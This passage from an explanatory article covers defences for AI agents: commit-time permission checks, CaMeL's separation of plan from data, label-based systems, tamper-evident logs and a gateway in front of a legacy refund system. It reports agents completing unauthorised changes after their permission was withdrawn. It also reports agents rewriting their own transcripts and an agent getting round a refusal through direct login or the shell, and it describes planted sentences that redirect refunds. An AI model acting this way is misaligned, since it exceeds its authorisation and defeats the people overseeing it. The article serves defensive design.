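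He also tested coding agents that fixed a bug and then tried to publish the result after the owner had silently withdrawn permission to publish to the live system. A service that checked only whether the files had changed published all twelve versions. A service with the commit-time check published none, and in eleven of the twelve cases the agent then published to a test site it had separate permission to use. The instructions had named that site as a fallback, so agents may cope less well with a refusal when they have no fallback.

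In a related study of five models, agents usually completed unauthorised changes when nobody told them they no longer had permission, even when they could have looked it up. Telling an agent to reread the approval therefore does not replace a check in the service. That check took less than a millisecond on average.

The guarantee covers only facts listed in the policy and changes made through the protected service. If nobody listed "the customer has received a replacement" as a reason to stop, the refund will go through unless the manager withdraws the approval. The check also can't undo a disclosure of information.

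### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tries to stop hostile text from changing the plan in the first place. It develops Willison's earlier idea of using two models, one with tools and one that reads untrusted text. Suppose an employee asks an agent to refund the customer in ticket 88 for a broken item. CaMeL would handle the job roughly as follows:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and the list of tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program that reads ticket 88, finds the order number, looks up the order and refunds the item's price to the card the customer used.
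2. An ordinary interpreter, which is conventional software and not a model, runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs the order number, the interpreter gives the ticket to a second model that has no tools. This model can return only a value of the requested kind, such as a number.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything calculated from that value keeps the label.
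5. Before each tool call, a fixed policy checks the labels. For a refund, it could require that the destination come from the order record and never from the ticket.

If the ticket asks the agent to email the customer list to a stranger, the request has no effect on the plan, because the planning model never reads it. If the planning model mistakenly wrote a program that took the refund's destination account from the ticket, the policy would stop the refund at the last step.

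The ticket can still influence the values. A planted sentence might get the second model to return a valid order number that belongs to another customer. To prevent this, the policy would need to require that the order belong to the customer who sent the ticket. CaMeL can enforce that rule, but someone at the company has to think of it.

This separation makes the agent less flexible. In tests by its designers, CaMeL completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than an agent without the defence. Some requests, such as "do what this email asks", can't become a plan until the agent has read the data.

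CaMeL does little to stop a hallucinated plan. Suppose the employee forgets to give a ticket number and the planning model makes one up. CaMeL treats the number as trusted because it came from the planning model, so it doesn't block the refund, and the money goes to the wrong customer. The planning model could also misread a request to refund one item as a request to refund the whole order. To catch these errors, a company needs to check whether values are correct and actions are permitted, as well as where the values came from.

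Other systems use similar labels. FIDES hides sensitive tool results from the model by replacing them with variables, as Shah and Kathrotia explain, and RTBAS prevented every targeted attack on AgentDojo with a small loss in completed work. But RTBAS uses a model to judge which data influenced a tool call, and an attacker could try to mislead that model too. Labels also spread, so if a program summarises a long session that includes one untrusted web page, the whole summary becomes untrusted and the agent may no longer be allowed to do anything useful with it. Summarising trusted and untrusted text separately reduces the problem.

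According to SC Media, no mainstream coding agent, including Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, has adopted CaMeL or the two-model design. These products sell because they handle tasks nobody planned for, and a fixed plan works worst on those tasks. A refund desk could use a fixed plan much more easily because it repeats a few tasks.

### Records that the agent can't change

Investigators need a record of the model's context to tell a planted sentence from a hallucination, but many agents keep that record in files they can edit. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts when running in the mode that skips permission prompts. When the researchers added a false entry to a saved session and resumed it, all three agents they tested loaded the entry as a message from the user, so editing a log is also a way to inject a prompt.

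Shah and Kathrotia recommend that the program around the model write each record to a store that the agent can't modify. Each record would include the source of everything the agent read, the values in each tool call, the person whose authority the agent used, the approval and how many times the agent had used it, and the result of each check. Existing logs fall well short of this. In one study they cite, agents' logs rarely included approvals and never included times.

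To make tampering visible, each record can contain a short fingerprint that depends on the record before it:

$$h_i=H(r_i,\,h_{i-1})$$

Here *r* is the record, *h* is its fingerprint and *H* is a standard function whose output changes if its input changes. Altering an old record changes its fingerprint, so it no longer matches the one used to calculate later fingerprints. Someone who can rewrite the whole store could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the company should keep at least the latest one somewhere else.

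### A gateway in front of an old system

None of these protections requires replacing an old program, but most need somewhere to run. Suppose a company's order system from the 1990s has one login with full access, saves every entry permanently and shows the same code for several different errors. The company can put a gateway in front of it, a small conventional program that holds the only password and offers the agent a few fixed operations.

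For refunds, the agent might only be able to look up an order and propose a refund by giving a ticket number, an order number and an amount. It can't name a destination account, because the gateway always uses the customer's original payment method. If the old system has no API, the gateway can enter the refund through the screen with a fixed sequence of keystrokes, and compare the name on the screen with the expected customer before saving.

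Suppose ticket 88 concerns a broken lamp from order 5120, for which the customer paid $80. The employee signs in to the gateway under her own name and asks the agent to deal with the ticket. The agent looks up the order in a read-only copy of the order records, which the company refreshes every night. The copy leaves out bank details because an agent with read-only access can't change data but can still leak it.

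The agent then proposes an $80 refund. The gateway checks in the live system that order 5120 exists, that it belongs to the customer whose account sent the ticket, and that nobody has already refunded it. It uses its own permissions table to check that this employee may approve $80, because the old system can't distinguish between employees. The gateway has to take her identity from her sign-in, since trusting an email address in the request would repeat ServiceNow's mistake in BodySnatcher.

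The gateway holds the refund on a list until five o'clock so that she or a colleague can cancel it. At five it repeats the checks, because the nightly copy and the morning's approval may both be out of date. It then enters the refund with a unique reference number and reads the entry back. If the connection drops, it searches for that number before trying again, which avoids guessing what the error code means.

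The table shows how this arrangement would handle five bad requests.

| What the agent proposes | Likely cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A refund to a new bank account | Planted sentence | Impossible, because the operation takes no account |
| A refund for order 5210, which doesn't exist | Hallucination | Refused |
| A refund for order 5102, which belongs to someone else | Either fault | Refused |
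| A second refund for order 5120 | A false belief that the first one failed | Refused |
| An $80 refund for a lamp that wasn't broken | A planted or false claim | Accepted unless a person notices |

The gateway can't check whether the lamp was broken, because the old system's records can't show it. The company can limit the loss with a daily cap or ask for a photograph. A clerk would face much the same problem with a dishonest customer.

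Deletion needs a different arrangement because the old system can't undo it. The gateway can offer an operation that hides a customer record and leaves the deletion to a scheduled job a few weeks later. The delay has to be longer than the company usually takes to notice a mistake. If the company reconciles its accounts once a month, a seven-day delay would often be too short. As with Railway's delayed deletions, the record also needs a clear label until it is deleted.

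Backups protect against errors that get past everything else, provided that neither the agent's login nor the gateway's can alter them. PocketOS's backups were stored with the database itself. A company should also practise restoring its data, because a failed backup can otherwise go unnoticed until somebody needs it.

Restoring a database doesn't reverse a payment or recall an email, and it may not return the agent to its earlier state. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which a model's server kept temporary data from work that the program had cancelled and removed from the context. In 25 of 63 cases, the leftover data changed a later decision. After a serious error, starting a new session is safer than letting the agent continue.

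Somebody has to write the gateway and keep its rules current, and handing unusual cases to a clerk gives up part of the flexibility that made the agent attractive. The gateway can also contain bugs, like the supposedly read-only server that Anthropic published for Postgres. And it doesn't protect the system if the agent has another way in. If a script that the agent can read still contains the old password, the model may respond to a refusal at the gateway by logging in directly, much as Gemini's model turned to the shell.

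### Guidance for industrial operators

In December 2025, cyber security agencies from several countries, including CISA in the United States and ASD in Australia, published joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to understand AI's risks, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safes in place. The principles cover AI in general, so they don't specify permissions for each tool call an agent might make.

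For a pump on a basic Modbus network, a gateway could let the agent read the pressure and propose a new speed, but refuse any speed outside a range set by the plant's engineers. The network would also have to block every other connection between the agent and the controller. If the gateway fails, an independent mechanical relief valve can still release dangerous pressure, because the valve has no network connection that an agent could use to change it.

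In advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that applies to both offices and factories, David C recommends lowering an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. At the refund desk, an agent reading a customer's message could then do only what that customer could do. A customer can request a refund for their own order but can't approve it, so the agent could prepare the request, but an employee or a fixed rule would have to release the money.
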